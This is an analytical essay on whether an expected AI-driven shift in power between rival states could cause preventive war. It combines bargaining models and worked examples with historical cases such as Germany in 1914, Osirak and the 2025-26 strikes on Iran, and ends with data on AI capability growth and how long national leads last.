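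Chips could also produce a jump without anyone seizing a factory. Suppose some decisive capability appears only when one side holds more than a certain share of the world's computing power, and that crossing this line improves its odds by 30 points. If both sides know where the line is, the shipment that crosses it is worth fighting over. If they know only that it lies between 40 and 60 percent, with every point equally likely, moving from 40 to 41 percent carries a one-in-twenty chance of the jump, or 1.5 points on average. That expected shift is small enough to bargain over, so shared uncertainty about the line makes a bargain easier. But the risk per shipment grows as that side's share approaches 60 percent without crossing the line, and if both sides reliably learned where the line is, they would again face the full jump.

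A limit on chips would not cover everything that makes an AI system capable, and knowledge, training and experience are hard to hand over or destroy. Chadefaux accepts that this is true of military power in general, but argues that such assets mostly multiply the effect of material ones, so the sides can still set the balance by adjusting material capabilities. In his suggested formula, power depends on *M*<sup>*a*</sup>*I*<sup>1−*a*</sup>, where *M* is material capabilities and *I* is immaterial ones. If the two count equally (*a* = 0.5), a side that doubles *I* must halve *M* to keep its power unchanged. An agreed limit on chips would therefore have to tighten whenever better algorithms let a side get more from each chip, and a side that kept its algorithms secret could rise while respecting the limit.

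The nearest historical parallel in Chadefaux's article is the European Coal and Steel Community, which the Treaty of Paris established in 1951. France, West Germany and their partners placed their coal and steel industries, on which any war would depend, under a common High Authority. The Authority could fine members that broke the rules but could not physically force them to obey. The arrangement was useful as a safeguard mainly because it allowed monitoring, and a breach of such precise rules would have given early warning of hostile intentions. Germany's economy could meanwhile grow without alarming France.

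A body like the European Coal and Steel Community is conceivable for chips, but the Community started under easier conditions. West Germany had no army in 1951, and its partners were regulating a recovery that had barely begun. The United States and China would be pooling the chip industry while already competing over it.

### A build-up that the rival can see

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) describe how peace can hold without an agreement by the rising side to limit its power. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments, whereas the standard account of preventive war attributes them to economic growth that nobody chose. If a rival can see the decision to invest, the threat of preventive war deters the investment, and no war takes place.

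A simplified game with the running example's values shows how the threat works. The sides have been splitting each period's unit equally, which is worth 5 to each.

1. The rising side decides whether to invest, at a cost of 0.8. The investment has no immediate effect, but from next period it will cut the declining side's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4.
2. The declining side decides whether to attack while the odds are still 0.6.
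3. If it holds back, the sides share today's unit and any investment matures.
4. They bargain again. If the odds have not changed, they keep the equal split. If the rising side has invested, it dictates terms, leaving its rival with the 3.2 that war would by then be worth and taking 6.8 for itself.

Suppose first that the declining side can see the investment. If it waits, it gets 0.5 today and 3.2 from the next period on, for a total of 3.38 after discounting. Even if the rising side handed over all of today's unit, the total would be only 3.88. Attacking is worth 4.8, so the declining side attacks. The rising side can foresee that investing would bring a war worth 3.2 to it, minus the 0.8 it had spent, while not investing is worth 5. It therefore does not invest, and the declining side has no reason to attack.

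Suppose the declining side must choose without knowing whether its rival has invested. If the declining side were sure to wait, the rising side would get 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.8 − 0.8 = 5.82 from investing secretly, which is better than 5. The declining side therefore cannot assume that its rival will hold back. Attacking every time would not make sense either, because the rising side would then have no reason to invest, and the declining side would be giving up a peace worth 5 for a war worth 4.8.

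In equilibrium, both sides randomize, each at the rate that leaves the other indifferent. The declining side loses 1.42 by waiting if the rising side has invested (4.8 − 3.38), and 0.2 by attacking if it has not. It is indifferent when the probability of investment is 0.2 ÷ 1.62, or about 12 percent. The rising side is indifferent when its rival attacks about half the time. Most attacks therefore fall on a side that has not invested.

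Debs and Monteiro describe the same danger in general terms. A state that can hide its investment may be tempted to present the new balance of power as a fait accompli, and a rival that knows this may strike without conclusive evidence. In the example, the rising side can expect about 4.1 when investment can be hidden and 5 when it can't, so it would gain by giving up the ability to invest in secret. This is one reason a state might accept verification, meaning inspection or monitoring to check that it is keeping an agreement.

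### What the rivals would need to know

Better intelligence can make war more likely when power will shift whatever anyone does. But when one side chooses whether to cause the shift, and its rival can see that choice in time to stop it, better intelligence removes the first side's reason to invest. By Powell's test, the war in the game with hidden investment is caused by a lack of information. So if AI build-ups are visible and stoppable, the claim that shared knowledge cannot prevent conflict over AI is too strong.

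The declining side could not learn from a denial alone whether the rising side was investing, and it needs to learn of an investment before it matures. In the example, if it finds out one period later, its chance of winning has already fallen to 0.4 and war is worth only 3.2 to it. An AI company might complete a training run or make a research advance before a foreign government could detect it and decide what to do.

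A chosen shift can also become a given one over time. Building a data centre is a choice, but once it is running, the systems it will produce over the following months are partly settled. If a rival cannot undo the investment and the data centre's owner cannot credibly promise to shut it down, the remaining shift is given and Powell's conditions apply again.

What the declining side knows about the rising side's aims also matters, and knowing more does not always make peace more likely. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which rivals are uncertain whether their interests conflict. If the declining state practises limited containment, short of war, a hostile rising state has less to gain by pretending to be friendly. Cooperation is then stronger evidence of good intentions, enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war even during a large shift in power. In this model,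 preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own. Partial restrictions on chip sales might serve as this kind of containment, though they could also persuade the other side that the hostility is mutual.

### Why an open build-up might go ahead anyway

The peaceful result holds only if the rising side can do without the investment. But AI power may be a by-product of commerce. Chadefaux illustrates the general problem with China, which might refuse to slow its economic growth merely to reassure its neighbours. The same data centre can serve paying customers and a military, so a rival that sees it cannot tell what it is for. A limit strict enough to reassure the rival would also lose the owner business.

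How much this matters depends on when the commercial gains arrive. In the game above, the declining side would need 1.92 today to accept the fall in its chance from 0.6 to 0.4, and the rising side has only the 1 unit. If the investment also brought in 0.92 immediately, the rising side could buy its rival off, but it cannot pay its rival now with gains that come later. Suppose the rising side could keep those later gains only by winning a war in which its chance is 0.4. It would then invest openly and accept the attack that followed only if the gains were worth more than 6.5. That is a lot when everything else in dispute is worth 10, but AGI might be worth that much if its developers are right about it. The two sides would then fight even with full information, because the rising side could not commit to sharing the later gains.

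A second difficulty is that the models treat each side as a single decision-maker. A private developer may build a more capable system and earn the profit while its country bears the risk of attack. The threat of attack then deters the developer only if its government in turn puts pressure on it. Governments can do so more easily for work that needs large quantities of chips and electricity than for a new algorithm. Even so, a rival might reasonably doubt a government's promise of restraint if it had never seen that government stop one of its own companies.

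The rising side can later drop limits it accepts now. In the simplest case the bargain can still hold, because if the rising side breaks a limit openly and the declining side has kept its strength, the declining side can repeat its earlier threat. A limit therefore lasts more easily when rebuilding takes longer than the rival needs to notice and respond. A navy that has scrapped its battleships needs years to replace them. A company that has only switched off its chips can switch them on again the same day, while one that never bought them must find a supplier. Chadefaux adds that a new leader may value military strength for its own sake and abandon a schedule of reductions that his predecessor meant to keep.

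The side that accepts limits also fears that its rival will exploit its restraint. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, notes that coercion requires credible assurances as well as credible threats, because a state will comply only if it expects compliance to spare it the threatened harm. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear weapons programme after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in 2011 rebels backed by NATO overthrew and killed Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's leader had reason to be sceptical when an American official later proposed Libya as a model for disarmament.

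Debs doubts that weak assurances cause war by themselves. In his model, which includes private information, a side that expects its stronger rival to demand more later asks for better terms at the start. The same is possible in the running example. If the limits on the rising side were tight enough to raise its rival's chance of winning to 0.65, war would be worth 5.2 to the rival, which would no longer accept 5. The rising side could concede the extra 0.2 to avoid war, but it would want compensation before accepting such limits.

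Finally, the declining side may be unwilling to carry out its threat. Suppose that war would leave the winner only 4 instead of 8, perhaps because the rising side has nuclear weapons. Fighting now is then worth 2.4 to the declining side. The rising side can invest openly, hand over 0.96 of today's unit, and leave its rival as well off as if it had fought. After paying for the investment, the rising side gets 6.8, compared with 5 if it had not invested. With the other numbers unchanged, the threat is credible only if victory is worth more than about 4.2. A threat to sabotage an AI project might be credible where a threat of war is not, if sabotage takes few enough resources and does not lead to war.

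When the threat fails, the declining side sees the build-up but gives way, because it judges that a preventive attack would be worse. It may instead be able to invest as well, an option the simple game leaves out. Full visibility would then do nothing to stop a race, since each side could watch the other build and neither would dare to attack.

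## What history and experiments show about shifting power

The bargaining models show that an expected shift in power can lead fully informed rivals to war, but they don't show how often this happens. Powell ends his handbook chapter by calling the mechanism's empirical importance "an open question". He also notes that the models are too general for anyone to say which parameter values are realistic.

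Wars are hard to use as tests of whether shifting power causes conflict, because rivals whose relative power is changing usually also keep secrets from each other, and either could explain the war. Laboratory experiments can separate the two causes. Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) used bargaining games to isolate the effects of private information and of the commitment problem. The commitment problem sharply increased the risk of conflict. When power was about to shift, removing private information made no significant difference to how often conflict occurred. This supports the claim that shared knowledge cannot remove this kind of conflict, although private information may still cause conflict when power is stable.

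People in bargaining experiments often reject offers they consider unfair, even when nobody has private information and no shift in power is coming. Comparing the amount of conflict in two versions of a game is therefore more informative than looking at the amount in either one alone. A game played for modest sums also leaves out much of what restrains governments, such as the prospect of mass death and the advice of officials who would have to run the war.

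### Expected power and the start of wars

Outside the laboratory, researchers have to estimate what leaders expected, because the theory concerns the power rivals thought a state would have later, while records of armies, populations and industry measure the power it had at the time. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, used a statistical model's forecasts of states' future power in place of leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected future chance of winning a war rises, its rival becomes more likely to start a war against it.

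This finding is more specific than a correlation between changing power and war, because it also concerns who attacks. On average, the declining side does, as the theory predicts. But a model's forecasts of power may differ from what leaders believed. If a government attacked because it greatly overestimated its rival's growth, the war would be a case of misperception but could still appear in the data as support for the theory.

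A study that pools many pairs of states can find that larger expected shifts in power make war more likely on average, without showing how large a shift must be to lead to war. In Powell's models, that threshold depends heavily on how the sides bargain.

Some of the most dangerous shifts in power may be missing from the historical record. If Debs and Monteiro are right that the threat of attack deters visible military investments, rising states avoid the shifts most likely to provoke a war. The record would then understate how dangerous such a shift would be if it went ahead.

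Many shifts in power went ahead peacefully, as Randall Schweller points out in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992). He argues that leaders of declining authoritarian states have preferred preventive war, while declining democracies have accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. He claimed that no democracy had ever started a preventive war.

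Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* classes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a preventive war, since its aim was to stop Saddam Hussein from acquiring nuclear weapons. If so, Schweller's rule no longer holds. But the invasion is poor evidence for the commitment explanation, because inspectors later found that Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme. The attackers feared a shift in power that was not under way, and better information would have removed that reason for war.

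### Legislatures and long civil wars

Powell finds the strongest statistical support for the mechanism in the politics of American states, where parties that expect to lose power try to entrench their policies. Rui de Figueiredo studied the line-item veto, which lets a governor strike single items from a budget. A party that usually holds the governorship but rarely the legislature has a reason to give the governor this veto while it controls the legislature, because its rivals will then find it harder to undo its policies later. A party that dominates both branches has no such reason. De Figueiredo found that the adoption of the veto fits this account. With Richard Vanden Bergh, he also found that Democrats who expected their control to be temporary were more likely to pass laws prescribing how agencies must make decisions.

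The parties in these cases can all see the election results, so they probably know more about the coming shift in power than most military rivals do. But the shift is large only because the rules give control of a chamber to a bare majority, so a few seats can transfer almost all of the power. No such rule governs the balance between armies, and Powell considers the evidence of limited relevance where institutions are weak.

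Civil wars are closer to the conflicts the theory is meant to explain, and a quarter of them last a decade or more, longer than private information can easily account for. Fearon observes that both sides in Sri Lanka kept fighting in the hope that luck and effort would bring victory. He finds it hard to imagine that either had secret reasons to be more optimistic than the other. Powell conjectures that private information matters more at the start of a war. In his account, sides that can satisfy each other discover this early and settle, so the wars that continue are mostly ones where one side has become confident that its opponent wants more than it is willing to give.

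The length of these wars is evidence against one explanation, but it doesn't establish another. A war might also last a long time because commanders profit from it or because leaders cannot control their own fighters.

A detailed study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 civil wars, drawn at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945, gives more direct evidence that power can shift suddenly. Changes in foreign support for one side tended to coincide with the end of the war, and most did not appear to result from events in the war itself. This partly answers the worry that real shifts are seldom large enough to satisfy Powell's condition. But the study concerns how wars end, and it does not show that factions start or prolong wars because they expect a foreign patron to leave.

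### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons programmes allow a narrower test of whether shifting power causes conflict, because a finished bomb would abruptly change the balance between two rivals and the facilities that make it are vulnerable for years beforehand. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

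Most of these attacks took place in wars that had already begun. The Allies repeatedly struck a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. Such attacks show that governments value delaying a rival's bomb, but not that they will start a war to do so. The Iraqi raids on Iran's Bushehr power plant were part of a wider campaign against economic and industrial targets. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes up to that point in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Israel's attacks on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

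Governments have considered attacking nuclear programmes more often than the count of peacetime strikes suggests. Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona facility in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. The Kennedy administration discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's programme, and in 1994 American officials were prepared to risk a war over North Korea's. China and Pakistan went on to build the bomb, as did North Korea after a temporary agreement broke down.

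Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed attacks and near-attacks on nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. Near-attacks included strikes that a leader authorised but that did not happen, and strikes that a cabinet-level official argued for in private. A history of violent conflict between two states made it more likely that one would target the other's programme. The estimated coefficient is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), and another team obtained the same figures from the original data and code. If the coefficient comes from a logistic regression, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, past violence multiplies the odds by about 17, with a 95 percent range from a little over 2 to more than 120. Even a seventeenfold increase can leave an attack improbable, because it would raise odds of one in ten thousand to only about one in six hundred.

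A shift in power alone is apparently not enough to cause an attack. Fuhrmann finds it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed British nuclear facilities in the early 1950s, even though a British bomb also changed the balance of power between the two countries. The bargaining models start with a dispute, and past wars between two countries are one sign that they have a serious one.

States are also more likely to consider attacking authoritarian governments, which their rivals expect to use nuclear weapons recklessly. Fuhrmann and Kreps think such fears tend to be exaggerated. If they are right, some of the pressure to attack comes from misperception, and accurate knowledge of the other side's aims would reduce it.

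The evidence is mixed on whether fear of the consequences stops states from attacking nuclear programs. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), an earlier version of the research, found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation does not generally deter attacks, and that states will accept substantial harm when they consider the threat serious. Such fears may still decide a particular case, however, and they mattered in several of Fuhrmann's case histories. American officials held back from bombing China and North Korea partly because they expected the military consequences to be too severe, and India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation.

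### Germany in 1914 and the United States after 1945

Individual cases show more clearly than statistics what the declining side knew. In 1914, German leaders had good evidence that power was shifting against them. Russia had recovered from its defeat by Japan faster than they had expected. It was enlarging its army and extending its railways, and a major military programme was due to finish in 1917. Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign minister, later recalled that Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, had urged a preventive war in the spring of 1914. Moltke expected that within two or three years Germany's enemies would be too strong for it.

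Russia's build-up was largely public, so German leaders mostly knew about the shift in power, even if German officers exaggerated what it would do to their chances. It is harder to tell what this knowledge contributed to the decision for war, because German leaders also doubted Russian warnings in July 1914, as Fearon notes. If the war resulted mainly from private information, they should have restrained Austria had they been certain that Russia would fight for Serbia. Leaders who wanted to fight before 1917 would have had no reason to stop even then. Berlin may have had both kinds of leader, and historians still disagree about how much weight to give to preventive fears, German ambitions, alliance commitments and military plans.

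The United States faced a larger shift after 1945 but did not attack. It alone had atomic weapons, and its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually but did not know when. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date, but the first Soviet test took place that August.

Uncertainty about when the Soviet Union would get the bomb probably made waiting easier, but it does not fully explain American restraint. The United States had few bombs in the first years after the war, and the Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. In the bargaining model, an incomplete victory with heavy losses is worth less, so the declining side may accept a large shift in power rather than attack. Schweller instead attributes the restraint to the United States being a democracy. The contrast with imperial Germany fits both explanations,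 so it does not establish which is right. Scholars can also make the model fit either outcome if they estimate the losses from war only after learning whether one occurred.

Calls for an attack continued after the American nuclear monopoly ended. Fuhrmann notes that some members of the American elite wanted preventive strikes on the Soviet Union during the 1950s, and that Soviet leaders seriously considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, when China already had the bomb. An attack could still be considered after a rival built its first weapon if the rival's arsenal was small enough to attack.

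### Osirak and Iran

Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is a clearer case of preventive attack, but the shift in power that Israel feared was far from certain. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites. Those safeguards should have made it difficult for Iraq to use the reactor for weapons, and Fuhrmann judges that Iraq was not on the verge of building any. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, nevertheless said that Saddam Hussein would have produced several bombs and that Israel would have been lost.

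Israel therefore knew about the investment and suspected its purpose. Even with a complete inventory of Iraqi equipment, Israel could not have known what Saddam would do with it in later years. The attack fits the commitment explanation if Iraq was sure to seek a bomb and could not credibly promise to stop, but if Iraq would have kept to its safeguards, Israel attacked because it misjudged its rival.

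Less was known about Iran's nuclear programme after the first attack on it than before, the opposite of what better intelligence would produce. In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than media coverage implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran and its scattered facilities would be hard to destroy. Israel and Iran then exchanged direct strikes in 2024, which gave them some of the history of open violence they had lacked.

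In June 2025 Israel, joined by the United States, attacked Iranian nuclear sites during a 12-day war. Until then, IAEA inspections had taken place almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency estimated that Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Scientific American describes as enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Iran denied that it wanted a bomb. The attackers therefore knew fairly well how much declared material Iran had, but Iran's intentions remained in dispute.

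The strikes destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants. An early classified American assessment, which RTÉ's *Iran-Israel war* covered that month, suggested that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while President Trump claimed total destruction. An attack that only postpones a shift in power leaves the declining side facing much the same choice again, and the conflict did return when the United States and Israel began a second war on 28 February 2026.

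By then, inspectors had been unable to visit any of Iran's four declared enrichment facilities since the first strikes. Trump repeatedly justified the new war by citing an imminent nuclear threat, although the US government had earlier described the key sites as "obliterated". Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) examines this contrast. American and Israeli officials also cited Iran's missiles, its support for armed groups abroad and its repression of protests at home. Given these other stated motives, it is uncertain whether the war would have started over the nuclear programme alone.

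The fighting eased in April, and in June the two governments reached an interim deal, which ABC News' *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026) describes as an attempt to end the war. Fighting resumed in July. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. By mid-November the agency still could not locate the highly enriched uranium or rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. It also had not inspected an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

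Iran argues that it does not have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack, and it has suggested that an American reward for information could lead inspectors to spy for Washington. Inspections might reassure Iran's enemies, but they could also show them where to strike. Iran would have to trust its enemies not to use the information for an attack, so their lack of information is now partly a commitment problem too.

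## How large an AI power shift would have to be

Nobody knows how much advanced AI would change a state's chance of winning a war, whereas governments that considered attacking a nuclear programme at least knew what a finished bomb would do. In the running example, where war leaves 8 of the 10 units at stake, a fall in the declining side's chance of winning from 0.6 to below about 0.53 can be enough to cause war. A war between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, might leave far less, in which case the fall would have to be larger. Some analysts think AI could cause a fall that large, above all by making a rival's nuclear weapons useless.

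### The case for a very large shift

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to help train new ones, and if the systems become good enough at this, each generation could shorten the wait for the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expects a period of "great acceleration". It thinks the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in export controls and stopping Chinese labs from copying American models through their outputs. Anthropic has an interest in this forecast because it would gain from both measures. Faster research would also mean that each month of a lead represents more progress. If AI made research ten times faster for the leader alone, a seven-month lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the old speed.

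The leader could then turn its research to weapons. Goldstein and Salib imagine a state that sets millions of AI scientists to work on hypersonic missiles and directed-energy weapons, flies millions of combat drones with AI pilots, and attacks its enemies' computer networks on the same scale. Such a state might win a conventional war against anyone, and might want to fight one before its rivals also developed AGI.

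Nuclear weapons would still protect those rivals unless AI could neutralise the weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Goldstein and Salib discuss, claims that superintelligent systems could use better sensors to find an adversary's warheads and billions of tiny drones to disable them. The first state to manage this would soon be the only nuclear power, and could demand tribute or annex territory. In the running example, its rival's chance of winning would fall from 0.6 to about zero.

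A rival might foresee losing its deterrent and still be unable to prevent it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states generally take a very long time to modify their strategic defence systems. If AI sped up science enough, an attacker might find new ways to defeat a deterrent faster than its owner could repair it. The paper also considers the opposite outcome, in which AI helps the defender innovate fast enough to keep retaliation possible, at the risk of an arms race.

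*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) turns the strongest version of the argument into a formal model. In it, a state whose AGI does what its owner wants dominates the runner-up in every domain, and the runner-up has no means of striking back. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike disarms the enemy with probability *π* and otherwise brings a loss *D*. If the attacker also bears a cost *I* in either case, striking pays only when success is worth more than

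[*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] ÷ *π*.

With *D* at 100 and *I* at 1, success must be worth about 12 to the attacker if the strike has a 90% chance of working, and 102 if it has a 50% chance. Fear of retaliation can therefore restrain an attacker even when its odds look good. The model assumes that this restraint is absent from the AGI race, so it cannot show whether AGI would remove it.

### Why a nuclear deterrent is hard to remove

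Fearon argues, in a chapter of the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues called *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, that a nuclear-armed state no longer needs a large economy or large forces to survive. It can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. The United States has thousands more warheads, yet it can neither safely invade North Korea nor make it stop its weapons programme. Fearon reasons that AGI would change this only if it made possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence.

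A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of warheads at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as planned. If the enemy has 200 weapons and the attacker destroys each with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is about 13 percent. At 0.999 per weapon, the chance is 82 percent, which leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one survives.

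The attacker would also need to know which of these figures was right, and it could not find out because it cannot rehearse the whole operation against the real target, even though it can test a missile. AGI might produce better simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether they were better or badly misleading. Decoys would make it even harder to determine the right figure.

An attacker might try to disable the weapons by cyberattack instead. Fearon expects an attack on communications alone to have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks more strictly than they do now. Goldstein and Salib add that the bombs and missiles can run on 1950s technology, and that seawater limits how far a submarine's engine noise carries usable information. But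 they are less confident than Fearon and think the systems that transmit launch orders might be open to attack.

Fearon considers a perfect missile defence even less likely than a perfect first strike. The attacker can add decoys and use missiles that change course at random, which even a superintelligent system cannot predict without information it has no way of getting. A state facing a working shield could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by smuggling small devices into its enemy's cities or releasing underwater vehicles near its ports. Russia's work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence. If AI made it possible to track submarines throughout the oceans, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

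Fearon concedes that his argument would fail if AGI could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the smaller worries. A more ordinary problem is that countermeasures might not be ready before an attack. An analysis from West Point's Modern War Institute gives some reason to think they could be. AI should help the side that hides weapons as well as the side that looks for them, for instance by running fleets of underwater drones that imitate submarines. Any decisive lead may be brief and hard to recognise while it lasts. A state could probably add decoys or change patrol routes much faster than it could build a new missile.

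Some countermeasures would preserve deterrence but raise the risk of an accidental or rogue nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib expect that a state afraid of losing its arsenal might give more officers the authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, even though an adversary could manipulate the AI systems making them. North Korea announced in 2022 that a nuclear strike would follow automatically if an attack endangered its command system.

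### What AI could win without defeating a deterrent

AI could still shift power in disputes that neither side would risk nuclear war over, and against countries that have no nuclear weapons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the gains from being first would be real but easy to overstate. Armies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose part of the time. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a successful deception, and it could have failed if French and British generals had reacted sooner and cut off the advancing army. An AGI might identify the best gamble available, but that gamble could still fail.

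Speed might matter more than cleverness, since fast AI systems could direct drone swarms that overwhelm local defences. But Weisiger points to the war in Ukraine, where each advance in drones has led the other side to respond with jamming or nets. Modern firepower would also destroy the new systems quickly, so an army that relied on AGI could fight only as fast as its factories replaced them. Winning battles would not guarantee political control either. The United States had enough military strength in Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to install the governments it wanted.

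These limits come from wars in which people ran the factories. If AI made arms production much faster, Weisiger's point about resupply would apply less. Fearon thinks the most important military effect of AGI may come from a more productive defence industry, but he expects political and organisational obstacles to slow it down. He also allows that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

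The size of the shift therefore depends on what is in dispute. Goldstein and Salib judge that if the United States lost the AGI race but kept a working deterrent, it could no longer police the world but could still defend its own territory. Its chance of prevailing in the South China Sea might fall sharply with little change in its chance of surviving as a state.

### The running example with nuclear costs

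Suppose that war leaves the winner 2 instead of 8. With a 0.6 chance of winning, fighting now is worth 1.2 to the declining side. If the rising side makes all the offers, the declining side attacks only if

1.2 − 1.8*p*′ > 1,

where *p*′ is its chance of winning next period. The chance must therefore fall below about 0.11. A fall to 0.2 made war certain when war left 8, but with nuclear costs the declining side accepts it.

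If war leaves less than about 1.67 units, fighting now is worth less to the declining side than the one unit that the rising side can hand over today. No shift in power is then large enough to cause war, even one that reduces the declining side's chance of winning to zero.

| What war leaves the winner (of 10) | Chance below which the declining side attacks, if the rising side captures the later surplus | The same, if the declining side captures it |
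|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.39 | never attacks |
| 2 | 0.11 | never attacks |
| 1.5 | never attacks | never attacks |

A very fast shift weakens this result. With a discount factor of 0.99, a war that destroys four-fifths of the benefits leaves 20 of 100. Fighting now is worth 12 to the declining side, while the payment it can receive today is still at most 1. If the rising side makes all the offers, the declining side attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall below about 0.56. Nuclear destruction does little to deter the attack, because the declining side is comparing war now with war later, and the destruction reduces the value of both.

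The declining side would choose peace instead if it expected to keep even a modest share of the surplus that peace preserves. In this example, 14 percent of the later surplus would be enough, even if its chance of winning fell to zero. Fearon gives a reason to expect that it would get some share. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one, so the stronger state cannot simply dictate terms.

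### When subjugation is worse than nothing

The analysis so far assumes that the worst outcome for the declining side is to get nothing. A government might consider subjugation worse, because a dominant rival could take away things that were never in dispute, such as the country's independence or its people's lives. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival, and warns that adversaries might risk nuclear war to avoid it.

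Suppose war leaves only 1, so that fighting now is worth 0.6 to the declining side. If it waits, it gets at most 1 today plus 0.9 times the value of what comes next. Attacking is better if that value is below about −0.44. A future loss of less than half of one period's benefits is therefore enough to restore a motive for war that the destructiveness of nuclear war had removed.

The threshold changes if defeat in a war today would also lead to subjugation. Attacking would then carry a 0.4 chance of subjugation, so the declining side would attack only if it valued subjugation below −0.8. Nuclear war may also be worse than nothing. A government that valued nuclear war at −5 would attack only to avoid a future worse than about −6.7.

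A declining side that expected its rival to gain an advantage might attack even if it knew the rival had no present wish to harm it, because nobody could hold the rival to a promise of restraint. This reasoning applies only if the declining side also expects to lose the ability to refuse its rival's demands. A state with a working deterrent could threaten nuclear use before it accepted terms worse than war, so the case for attacking depends on the premise, which Fearon disputes, that the shift in power would take that ability away.

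### How fast AI is improving and how long leads last

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of capability. Growth in the best score on the index sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its first models designed to reason before answering, compared with 6 points for models of the older kind. METR's Time Horizon benchmark, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, shows a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024.

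The acceleration roughly coincided with the new reasoning models and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. These changes could also explain it, so it is only weak evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. If AI were greatly speeding up its development, the line should eventually bend upwards. But the index does not measure research speed, so a straight line does not rule out some acceleration in research.

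Individual models do not stay ahead for long. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took first place between then and June 2026, and Epoch AI calculates that they held it for a median of about seven weeks. None held it for more than 98 days. Some of these changes in the lead fall within the margin of error, and counting only clear improvements would make several leads moderately longer.

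The lead between countries has been far more stable. Every top model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found a similar gap. It judged GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In Z.ai's own comparison on coding benchmarks, GLM-5.2 ranked between two Anthropic models that were no more than two months old.

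Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit a leader's ability to keep advanced AI from others. Between January and late May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or six on a stricter test, according to Epoch AI. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

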